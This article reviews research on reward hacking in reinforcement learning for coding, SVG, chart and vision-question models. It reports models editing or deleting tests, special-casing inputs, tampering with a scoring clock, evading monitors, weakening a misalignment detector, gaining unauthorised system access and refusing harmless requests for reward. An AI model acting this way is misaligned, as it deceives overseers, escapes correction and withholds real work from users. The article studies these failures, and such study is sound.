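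## When code training rewards passing the grader instead of doing the task

The bill-splitting patch that gave every leftover cent to one person was an honest mistake that the tests missed. Coding models have also earned credit without doing the task. Some use special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answer whenever the input matches a test. A model that can reach the test files may edit or delete them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a developer whose assistant deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug, and a case in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with the clock that a scoring program relied on. Other models have found the fix in the repository's history, which still held later commits.

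These exploits need different checks. Additional hidden tests catch special-casing, since the code fails on inputs it wasn't written to handle, but they can't catch a copied fix, because it is correct. To prevent or detect copying, a developer has to delete the later commits beforehand or read the record of what the model did.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

A passing score doesn't normally show how a model achieved it. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem by using tasks that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. Zhong and colleagues took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short algorithmic exercises, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests so that they contradicted the written description. A "one-off" alteration changes one expected value. For the bill-splitting task, the test might require `[335, 333, 333]`, which adds up to $10.01. A "conflicting"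 alteration keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result from the same input. For SWE-bench, the team discarded any altered task whose tests passed with the original fix or an empty patch.

The models could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. The instructions for the main results told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. The cheating rate is the share of tasks a model passes, so the ideal rate is zero.

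GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. Pass rates were much lower on the short exercises, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Stronger models tended to cheat more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but also special-cased inputs, returned objects that counted as equal to anything, and wrote functions that gave a different answer on a later call. Small changes to the instructions had large effects.

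| Change to the setup | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt replaces a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt replaces a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt replaces a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Model may stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
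| Model may stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. That conflict doesn't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt dropped the demand to pass. The option to stop probably reduced cheating because it ended the run. Without it, the software kept returning failed attempts for another try. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

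Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code that special-cased the test inputs.

All eight models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models. The benchmark also tests only finished models, so its results can't be used to determine whether they learned to exploit graders during reinforcement learning or earlier. The results do show that exploits are well within the ordinary behaviour of coding models, so training could reinforce them.

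### Which weaknesses training finds

A grader can have many weaknesses that training never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a model will exploit first by counting. GRPO, the training method that reinforces rollouts scoring above their group's mean, can only reinforce an exploit that the model produces and the grader accepts. The expected number of rewarded exploits in each training step is the exposure:

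exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of rollouts in a step, and p is the share of them in which the model produces the exploit. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of those exploit rollouts that the grader accepts.

The experiments used mathematics problems. A language model judged each answer against a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Some judges of this kind will accept an answer that is just "{" or "Thought process:". Each training step had 32 problems with eight rollouts each, so N was 256.

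Lyu and colleagues found only 19 such answers in 174,760 unprompted responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model in training. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded about one every 36 steps. They therefore added 14 patterns through a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They made three versions of the model, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

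The table works out the exposure for two patterns and two judges, with the planted share standing in for p. (Lyu and colleagues measured p by sampling each fine-tuned model, but its order followed the planted shares.)

| Judge | Pattern | Judge accepts | Exposure at 0.3% | Exposure at 1.2% | Exposure at 4.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | "{" | 63% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | "Thought process:" | 61% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
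| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "{" | 13% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "Thought process:" | 37% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

For example, 256 × 0.04 × 0.63 gives about 6.5 rewarded exploits a step. In the main experiment, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. On hard problems, all three versions of the model learned to exploit the first judge during training. Only one learned to exploit the second, the version in which "Thought process:" had the 4.0% share. Yet the first judge was more accurate in an ordinary test, at 97.9% against 93.3%, so a lab that chose by accuracy would have picked the judge that was exploited in more versions.

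Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in six, and the pattern the model produced most often came first in two. Exposure also predicted timing, with a doubling of exposure roughly halving the number of steps before an exploit took hold.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. Six used models with only two planted patterns, making up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. The patterns were chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Predictions based on exposure were correct every time. Exploitation began within the predicted windows, but always earlier than the central estimate. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering an exploit. The prediction was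 right in three of these. Blocking the pattern that had previously dominated delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the model exploited a different one.

The wrong prediction shows what the simple count leaves out. Exposure had pointed to a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge was already accepting 26% of all the model's answers, so the notice did hardly better than average and never took hold. A more exact score replaces the acceptance rate with the expected advantage:

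p × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts at the start. For the notice, the part after p comes to about 0.09. For the pattern that won, a boast about advanced algorithms that the judge accepted 61% of the time, it is about 0.8.

The same arithmetic explains why none of the exploits took hold on easy problems. The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of early answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

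It also explains why the first exploit may not last. Once most responses in a group use that exploit, the group's mean reward approaches the exploit's acceptance rate, and only responses the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In both runs that planted "{" and "Thought process:" for one judge, "{" spread first because the model produced it more often. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced it, because the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" only 69%.

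Exposure is only modestly better than the judge's acceptance rate at predicting which patterns training will exploit at all. Given one exploited pattern and one unexploited pattern from the core runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate. It has a clearer advantage in predicting which pattern training will exploit first. The evidence is also limited to one small model with planted habits, and a larger model may find exploits that nobody thought to list.

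For code, the same count suggests more exposure to rewarded exploits than Lyu and colleagues had to create artificially. A model passes an ImpossibleBench task only if it produces an exploit and the tests accept it, so the pass rate already combines the two factors. If a model behaved in training as GPT-5 did on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, 256 rollouts on such tasks would contain about 138 rewarded exploits. This is an extreme case, because GPT-5 could see the tests and had ten attempts. But training sets can contain impossible tasks by accident, such as tasks whose tests require something the prompt doesn't mention.

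The starting rate p can also change before reinforcement learning begins. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit graders but contained no demonstrations. The models then exploited graders more or less often, depending on what the documents said about Claude. The experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that ordinary writing about the problem could affect how often it occurs.

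### Why penalties can teach concealment

Developers can add a monitor, usually another language model, that looks for exploits and lowers the reward when it finds one. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on the longer SWE-bench ones. Exploits that the monitor misses still receive the full reward, so training shifts towards them.

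*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that in training environments where the monitor made systematic errors, penalties led models to exploit the reward in ways the monitor did not detect. Filtering out the flagged rollouts did not solve the problem either, because rollouts with undetected exploits remained in the training data.

Cloud's alternative trains on the flagged rollouts but confines their effect to added parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. The monitor never affects the reward, so evading it doesn't increase the model's reward. Deleting the added parameters reduced or stopped the exploits while preserving the improvement on the intended tasks. Cloud tested the method on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In a related experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a stronger model's rollouts,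 some containing exploits, without starting to use exploits itself. Both experiments were much smaller than the training of a leading coding model.

### From single exploits to general traits

The count extends to any behaviour that someone can recognise in a rollout, such as editing tests or admitting failure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly one batch of GRPO reinforces a behaviour:

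Δθ = κη × π × Ā

π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage. κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe, and Δθ is the resulting gain in the behaviour's log-weight, which governs how likely the model is to produce it. Lyu and colleagues' more exact score is the product π × Ā worked out for an exploit.

Suppose an exploit is the only way to pass. When one rollout in eight uses it, its advantage is 2.65, and multiplying that by the exploit's share of rollouts gives 0.33. When half use it, the advantage falls to 1 but the product rises to 0.5. A rare exploit therefore spreads slowly at first and faster as it becomes common, until most rollouts use it and few others remain for comparison.

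The Beam team compared such predictions with the results of 318 training runs. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped predict how common it would be afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Predictions that also took the reward into account were more accurate.

A behaviour can have a positive average advantage without causing any of the reward. All of a rollout's tokens share its credit, so a habit that accompanies good solutions will become more common along with them. If a model tends to skip explanations when it solves a problem quickly, training may make it terser even though explanations don't affect the grade, and fixing the grader would not help.

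Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for telling such causes apart. It breaks down the change in how often a trait appears during training into the pressures responsible and measures each one. Van der Weij, Schindler and their co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that it held up empirically across different reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with measurements, so that developers can remove the cause instead of suppressing the symptom. The framework measures pressures in a given training setup, not whether the resulting trait appears in unfamiliar settings.

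### Whether the habit spreads beyond coding tests

Anthropic studied that question in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt by outside researchers to reproduce the results, outlines the original study's design. The models learned about possible exploits from either their prompts or further training on synthetic documents, and then underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Those that discovered exploits later misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to those tasks.

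According to The Decoder, one model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being detected itself. After training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so a developer who tested it mainly by chatting would have missed the problem.

Strict prompts against exploits made sabotage and lying more likely. "Inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that exploits are allowed, offered a way to limit the damage. A plausible explanation is that when a model exploits a test despite a ban, training reinforces disobedience as well as the exploit, whereas a permitted exploit involves no disobedience. Inoculation doesn't prevent exploits, so the model may still be worse at the real task.

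The outside team wanted to know whether the result depended on Anthropic's models or its undisclosed training methods. It used openly available training software and found "some" of the same misalignment, in the words of the paper's title. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Claude, but the word "some" is a reason not to assume that the full effect appears everywhere.

In a follow-up around the end of August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained an extremely misaligned, reward-seeking model. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the work as a test of how bad such a model could get without human intervention. The experiment can show what reward-seeking might lead to, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

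The models in these experiments may have learned only how to act in settings that look like coding tests, without acquiring any general disposition to cheat or deceive. The split between conversation and programming fits this narrower reading well. So does ImpossibleBench, where a change of prompt took GPT-5 from cheating on nearly every task to cheating on almost none. Misbehaviour on unrelated evaluations counts against this reading, but only to a degree, because a model may recognise that an evaluation is a test.

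A more revealing experiment would keep the task the same and change what the model believes about its grader. A model with a narrow coding habit should behave the same way. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that adapts its behaviour to what it thinks its grader rewards. Such a model could look well behaved whenever it expected good behaviour to score well. A July 2026 paper in *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's online collection of its studies, found that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking even as visible misbehaviour declines.

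In theory, training a model in more varied environments should favor reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking can earn credit in every environment, whereas a trick suited to one environment earns credit only there. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking always becomes dominant if training is varied enough, but the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. If real training works this way, adding environments would make a model less likely to overfit any one of them and more likely to adapt to graders in general. Nobody has shown that the toy model's scaling holds for a large language model.

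Low rates of misbehaviour in newer models don't prove that the models are aligned. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41 to 51% of samples from Astra included a remark that it might be under evaluation. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

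The behaviour can do real harm even if it stays within test-like settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, so the incidents are not proof that rewarded exploits spread. In its later assessment, Anthropic warned that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. It also added a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

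## Training models to write SVG and chart code from the rendered image

When a model writes code to draw an image, the grader renders the code and compares the result with a target image or a description. The model has no test files to edit, so it can only exploit the grader through that comparison. Images can resemble each other in their pixels, outlines, subject or style, and a measure of one kind of similarity can miss the others.

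### Copying a target image

Rodriguez and colleagues developed Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback (RLRF), a two-stage method for training models to copy images as SVG code. They first fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on 1.7 million images paired with their SVG files. This stage trains a model to predict the next token of an existing file, without showing it the image its own code produces. The model may misplace a shape or get stuck repeating code in a long file, and the training does not measure how much these errors damage the image.

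The second stage is the reinforcement learning described in the opening section, in which the model draws each target image 64 times. This stage used 16,000 images, about 1% as many as the first stage, but the model made more than a million drawings. The training took about three days on 32 H100 processors.

The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. The simplest compares pixels:

R_img = 1 − (1/N) × Σ(target − drawing)²

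N is the number of pixel values, and the grader limits the result to between −1 and 1. Before subtracting, it rescales each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The formula then reduces to 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of pixels. A perfect copy scores 1, and a drawing with a correlation of 0.9 scores 0.8. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a washed-out copy would also score 1. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the rescaling to emphasise structure over exposure and large uniform areas. Another term uses an edge detector to find the outlines in each image, thickens and blurs them, and compares them in the same way.

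A third term uses DreamSim, a measure that combines three vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and compares the results:

R_sim = 1 − 2 × sim

The paper calls "sim" a similarity, but the formula rewards likeness only if "sim" is a distance, with 0 for identical images. DreamSim also has a version that uses only outlines.

The last term discourages long files. If L is the number of tokens in the model's file and L* the number in the original,

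R_len = 1 − (max(0, L − L*/2) / L*)²

A file half as long as the original scores 1, a file of the same length scores 0.75, and a file 1.5 times as long scores 0.

### What improved, and on which images

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results before and after reinforcement learning. DINO similarity compares a vision encoder's outputs for two images, LPIPS uses another neural network to estimate how different the images look, and SSIM compares their local patterns of brightness and contrast.

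| Test images | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex images from the training source | 8.60 → 4.01 | 93.0 → 96.3 | 16.6 → 9.7 | 79.4 → 89.2 |
| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 91.0 → 93.5 | 24.1 → 21.1 | 81.9 → 73.9 |
| Fonts | 7.71 → 4.73 | 91.1 → 93.7 | 10.3 → 7.4 | 88.9 → 88.1 |
| Icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 85.2 → 90.0 | 13.4 → 12.1 | 88.3 → 81.6 |

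On images from the training source, the gain is large and looks genuine. Pixel error and DINO similarity are close to what the reward measured, but LPIPS and SSIM also improved, and the reward did not include them. The model's files averaged about 2,800 tokens longer than the originals after supervised training, but only about 250 longer after reinforcement learning. VTracer, a conventional tracing program, had a similar pixel error of 4.25 and took less than a second, but its files were about 13,000 tokens longer than the originals. The model's main advantage over such programs is therefore compact code that a person can edit.

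These figures come from the best of five attempts, chosen by pixel error. Choosing this way is reasonable for a copying tool, because the user has the target image, but the figures overstate how well a single attempt would do.

The two independent measures disagree on the emoji, fonts and icons, which the model never trained on. LPIPS improved on all three sets, while SSIM fell, by about eight points on emoji. The same happened with the smaller model. Rodriguez and colleagues write that reinforcement learning improved every measure on emoji and fonts, but their own table shows that SSIM fell on both. They attribute the weak results on icons to thin black lines, where a slight misalignment changes many pixels. This doesn't explain the emoji results, where SSIM fell even though pixel error also fell. Some of what the model learned carried over to new styles of image, but less than the rewarded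 measures suggest.

Supervised training was essential. Without it, reinforcement learning produced a pixel error of 14.23, worse than the 8.60 from supervised training alone, because GRPO can only reinforce good drawings that the model already produces occasionally. For the same reason, results improved steadily as attempts per image increased from 8 to 64, with no sign of levelling off. The team also dropped GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, because rewards rose faster without it. The team warns that its models become increasingly specialised in SVG and may get worse at following other instructions.

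The choice of reward had a fairly small effect on pixel error. The team trained the smaller model with seven combinations of reward terms, and all of them reduced its pixel error from 7.48 to between 4.50 and 4.90. Even DreamSim alone, which never compares pixels directly, reduced it to 4.90. However, each result comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the figures would not show any decline later in training.

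### Exploits of the comparison

Rodriguez and colleagues describe three ways their models raised the reward without drawing better. One exploited `viewBox`, the attribute that sets the dimensions of an SVG's canvas. The grader originally rendered the drawing at the size set by `viewBox` and resized the target to match. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which removed most of the detail from both images and artificially raised the score. The team fixed this by always rendering at the target's size.

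In other runs the files became shorter and shorter until the output was unusable. The team attributes the collapse to the length term, which they say kept rewarding shorter files. In their formula, however, the reward stops increasing once a file is down to half the original length. The term would therefore push the model towards very short files and would not stop it going further, but it can't explain the whole collapse. Giving the term a small weight at first and raising it gradually worked better than a fixed penalty for short files.

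The third exploit appeared when the model drew from a written prompt and the grader used CLIP, which encodes images and text in a common space to measure how well they match. Because CLIP recognizes words in images, the model raised its similarity score by writing the prompt across the picture with SVG's `text` element. The team now removes such elements before rendering and adds a vision judge to the reward.

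These exploits are easy to notice because the results look absurd. The drop in SSIM on emoji is harder to notice because the drawings still look reasonable and most scores go up.

### Drawing from a description

A request for a pelican on a bicycle has no reference image, so the grader has to judge whether the drawing matches the description. Rodriguez and colleagues found that CLIP gave a weak signal for this, because it was trained mostly on photographs and the drawings consist of simple shapes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, using a small vision model that gives a yes-or-no judgment of whether the drawing matches.

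The model trained on photo captions scored higher on new photo captions by both available measures. The accuracy rating from a larger judge rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, and CLIP similarity rose from 22.50 to 24.42. On a separate set of illustration prompts, the judge's rating rose from 3.63 to 3.95, while CLIP similarity hardly changed, at 29.05 and 29.06. The larger judge belongs to the same model family as the one that supplied the reward, and may share its mistakes. CLIP is a poor measure of such drawings, so only human ratings could show whether the illustrations improved or the model learned to produce what this family of judges rates highly.

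Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, made similarity work better by changing the encoder. Their reward is

reward = valid × (1 + cos(caption, picture)) / 2

where "valid" is 1 if the response has the required format and the code renders, and 0 otherwise. The cosine measures how closely the encoder's representation of the picture matches that of the caption. The check also gives zero to any drawing that contains text elements, which blocks the exploit of writing out the caption. With an encoder called SigLIP, the trained model answered more of the prompt's content correctly than with CLIP. Adding a comparison with a reference image made little difference, so the main results use the caption alone.

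The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 95,000 captions, half from photographs and half from vector illustrations. They tested it on their own benchmark, SGP-GenBench, which includes 3,200 prompts that combine objects in specific ways, such as "a handbag on the left of a wine glass". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results out of 100.

| Model | Colours, shapes and textures | Positions and relations | Counting | Overall |
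|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.3 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 86.2 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 84.8 |

The model failed almost completely before training and did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, afterward. On another test, in which a model answers questions about the content of each picture, the trained model scored 0.596, higher than every commercial system, including Claude at 0.584. The two results suggest that training with a similarity reward is better at teaching a model to include the right things in a picture than at teaching it to arrange or count them.

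### What the model learned from similarity scores

The SVG code became longer and the drawings more detailed during training. After 30 steps, the model drew a motorcycle as a body, wheels, tyre marks, and a seat with handlebars. After 900 steps, it drew eight parts, including hubs, a headlight, and a tail light, and placed them more accurately. It used much the same basic shapes throughout, so the improvement came from combining them better.

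The model also began to add details the prompt hadn't asked for, often labelling them "optional" in code comments. For a prompt about people at a table with a cake, it added sprinkles, candles and crumbs. Chen and colleagues think these additions make the scene more natural and complete. But an encoder trained on many photographs of cakes may also score a picture higher when it contains the usual accompaniments, in which case the model would learn to add them whether or not the user wants them.

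The counting score reached 60.0 after 360 steps, then fell to 51.4 by step 780, while the score for colours rose from 81.0 to 84.7. The similarity that training rewarded was still increasing in later checkpoints. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern for text, but here it was confined to one part of the skill. The reward probably did little to keep the count accurate as the drawings became busier, because an extra donut hardly changes how well a picture matches a caption about donuts. A developer who watched only the overall score would have missed the decline, because gains elsewhere concealed it.

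The choice of encoder also affected the style. Models trained with CLIP tended to use plain red and blue, whereas those trained with SigLIP used muted greys and browns. Neither palette came from the prompts. The trained model also often draws an object larger than the canvas, so the renderer crops it. The result can look well framed, but anyone who edits the file will find the rest of the object outside the frame. A grader given only the rendered image cannot discourage this.

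Chen and colleagues tried to show that training had added real ability by estimating how many drawings they would have to sample from the model at step 30 to find one as good as a later checkpoint would produce. They estimated between one million and 100 million. In similar studies in mathematics, a few hundred or a thousand samples were enough to cancel out the benefit of training. The estimate extrapolates a fitted line far beyond the numbers of samples they tested. They also measured quality by SigLIP similarity, so the result mainly shows how far training raised the model's reward.

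Their experiment with training data is a better test of breadth. They trained three versions of the model on different mixtures of captions, then had a vision model answer questions about each version's pictures. Each version's score was the share of questions the vision model answered correctly.

| Training captions | Photograph captions | Object descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.265 | 0.385 |
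| Photographs only | 0.664 | 0.529 |
| Half and half | 0.632 | 0.560 |
| Illustrations only | 0.440 | 0.563 |

Each specialised model did best on the captions most like its training data, a sign of overfitting to the distribution of tasks. The model trained only on illustrations was far behind on photograph captions, but the one trained only on photographs scored just three points lower on objects than the model trained on the mixture. Even on captions unlike their training data, the specialised models did much better than the starting model, so most of what they learned was about drawing in general.

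### Charts and tables

An illustration can still be good with small errors, but moving a bar or a bubble in a chart changes the data. Common measures can fail badly on tables and charts. The flawed table in the opening section scored 0.92 on tree edit distance similarity (TEDS), which counts the changes needed to turn one table's markup into the other's, without using the rendered result. The flawed chart scored 0.99 on DINO, which is not very sensitive to small shifts.

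Liu and colleagues built Visual-ERM, a reward model, to replace these measures. It compares the original with the copy and lists the differences, giving each a type, a location, a description and a severity from 1 to 3. To get image pairs with known errors for training, the team had strong models insert errors into correct code, and also collected mistakes that weaker models made on their own. GPT-5-mini labelled the differences. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the resulting set of about 340,000 examples of charts, tables and SVG drawings.

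The list then has to become a number. If S is the sum of the severities for one attempt, and S_max is the largest such sum in the batch for that kind of task, the reward is

r = 1 + (1 − S / S_max)

for code that renders, and 0 for code that doesn't. Suppose a copied chart lacks an axis label (severity 2) and has a slightly wrong shade of blue (severity 1), and the worst chart in the batch has a total of 12. The copy then scores 1 + (1 − 3/12) = 1.75.

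Liu and colleagues trained models with each type of reward. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a column. The SVG model had already been fine-tuned for this task, so it had less room to improve.

| Reward used in training | Charts | Tables | SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| TEDS | not tested | 74.8 | not tested |
| DINO | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
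| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

Training with DINO improved results on charts, where the starting model's errors were large enough for DINO to detect, but seriously hurt results on tables, which depend on exact text. On SVG, the DINO-trained model's SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9, while its CLIP similarity rose slightly, from 92.5 to 92.7. Rodriguez and colleagues' emoji results show a similar pattern, with local accuracy declining while the overall impression holds up.

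Visual-ERM improved all three, and the models' average score on general questions about charts and documents stayed within 0.2 points of the original 78.3. A training step took 0.17 hours with Visual-ERM as the grader and 0.24 hours with DINO, a much smaller network that has to process each image in many pieces.

Visual-ERM is still far from reliable. On 1,335 test pairs, its F1 score for identifying differences (a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms) was 42.1 out of 100, compared with 5.3 for the model it started from and 40.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. On SVG, it scored only 28.3. A model trained against this grader for longer could exploit its many mistakes. The test may also overstate the grader's accuracy, because GPT-5-mini labelled its training data and was one of three models that drafted the test labels, although human reviewers then corrected them.

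The list of differences is also useful without any training. When Liu and colleagues gave the list to the original model and let it revise its charts three times, the average score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as much as reinforcement learning achieved. When the model had to find its own mistakes, the score fell to 65.7. The original model could evidently write much better chart code than it usually did, but it lacked the ability to see what was wrong. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from bringing out skill the model already had. Revision still added about three points after training, for a final score of 81.1.

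### What a flat reward curve can show

Liu and colleagues also cite the training curves as evidence of reward hacking. During training on charts, the text-similarity and DINO rewards rose quickly and levelled off, while the Visual-ERM reward kept rising. They interpret the plateau as a sign that the model had maximised those two rewards without improving the picture.

Progress can also plateau without the model having found an exploit. If a measure scores a faulty chart at 0.99, the score can barely rise any further, so its curve must flatten once the drawings are roughly right. After that, the scores within a group differ only slightly, and GRPO divides those differences by an equally small standard deviation, which turns noise into full-sized advantages. In this case, the DINO-trained model's final chart score improved by 6.5 points, which is evidence against the hacking explanation.

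The table experiment had the opposite problem. With TEDS as the reward, the reward curve rose steadily, but the trained model was worse on average than the one it started from. Its TEDS score on new tables barely moved, from 78.9 to 79.2 on one benchmark and from 72.7 to 73.0 on another. A general trick for fooling TEDS should have raised those scores too. More likely, the model overfit to the training tables, or those tables differed too much from the test ones.

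So the model with the flat curve was better than the one with the rising curve. Even the rising curve for Visual-ERM is hard to interpret if it shows the reward as defined above, because the scale depends on the worst attempt in each batch, which changes during training. Rescoring the same outputs with an independent measure would give better evidence.

### Right answers with invented evidence

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models that answer questions about images. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and compared the training reward with the judgments of a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The models wrote answers, not code, and most of the questions were about safety, where the model should help with harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The setup lets researchers change the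 reward, training algorithm and model size separately.

The team describes three forms of hacking. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because refusing earns reward. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to earn reward without basing its answer on the image. In reward-form hacking, it answers every question with the same high-scoring template.

Under the simplest reward, a small imbalance can produce the first of these. A refusal earns +3 on a risky image and −1.5 on a harmless one, while an answer earns −3 and +1.5. The basic training set had 234 risky and 415 harmless examples. A model that ignored the images and always refused would average (234 × 3 − 415 × 1.5) / 649, or about +0.12, while one that always answered would average −0.12. Refusing everything therefore earns more reward, although most of the requests are harmless.

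A second reward gives up to three extra points for using the same words as a reference answer. A standard refusal can't get these points when the reference is a helpful reply. A third also gives credit for naming things in the image that are on a prepared list, and deducts points for unsupported words. The table gives the reward hacking rate, the percentage of answers the large model classified as hacking.

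| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or answer only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus words from a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus objects named in the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but improving the reward helped small models more than doubling their size did. Rewarding models for naming objects made results slightly worse at every size, probably because a model can list objects without using them in its reasoning. At 2 billion parameters, the difference is only about seven of the 320 test examples, so the consistency across sizes is stronger evidence than any single figure.

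Yao and colleagues also measured how often reinforcement learning made answers worse. With the simplest reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers got worse, compared with 26.4% when the reward included the reference answer. Average quality rose slightly in the second case, so the average alone doesn't show that many answers got worse.

The team also measures the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among answers that earn more reward than the earlier model's answer to the same question. In several settings it was higher than the overall hacking rate, which the team takes as proof that training created new failures. This shows that the reward favoured hacking, but the earlier model may have hacked on some of the same questions, so the direct before-and-after comparison is better evidence.

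To compare algorithms, the team used a reward that gave five points for one exact refusal sentence. The hacking rate was 48 to 53% with GRPO and 67 to 68% with RLOO, a related method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is unreliable. But GRPO also raised the reward most slowly in the smallest model, so part of its advantage may be that the short run ended before the model learned the refusal.

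In the case closest to chart code, a model reads a chart and answers correctly, but supports the answer with details that aren't in the picture. A reward for the answer alone can't distinguish this from real reading. Yao and colleagues give an example but don't report how often this happened. They report that a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold on chart questions while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Adding a vision judge to check the evidence reduced the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

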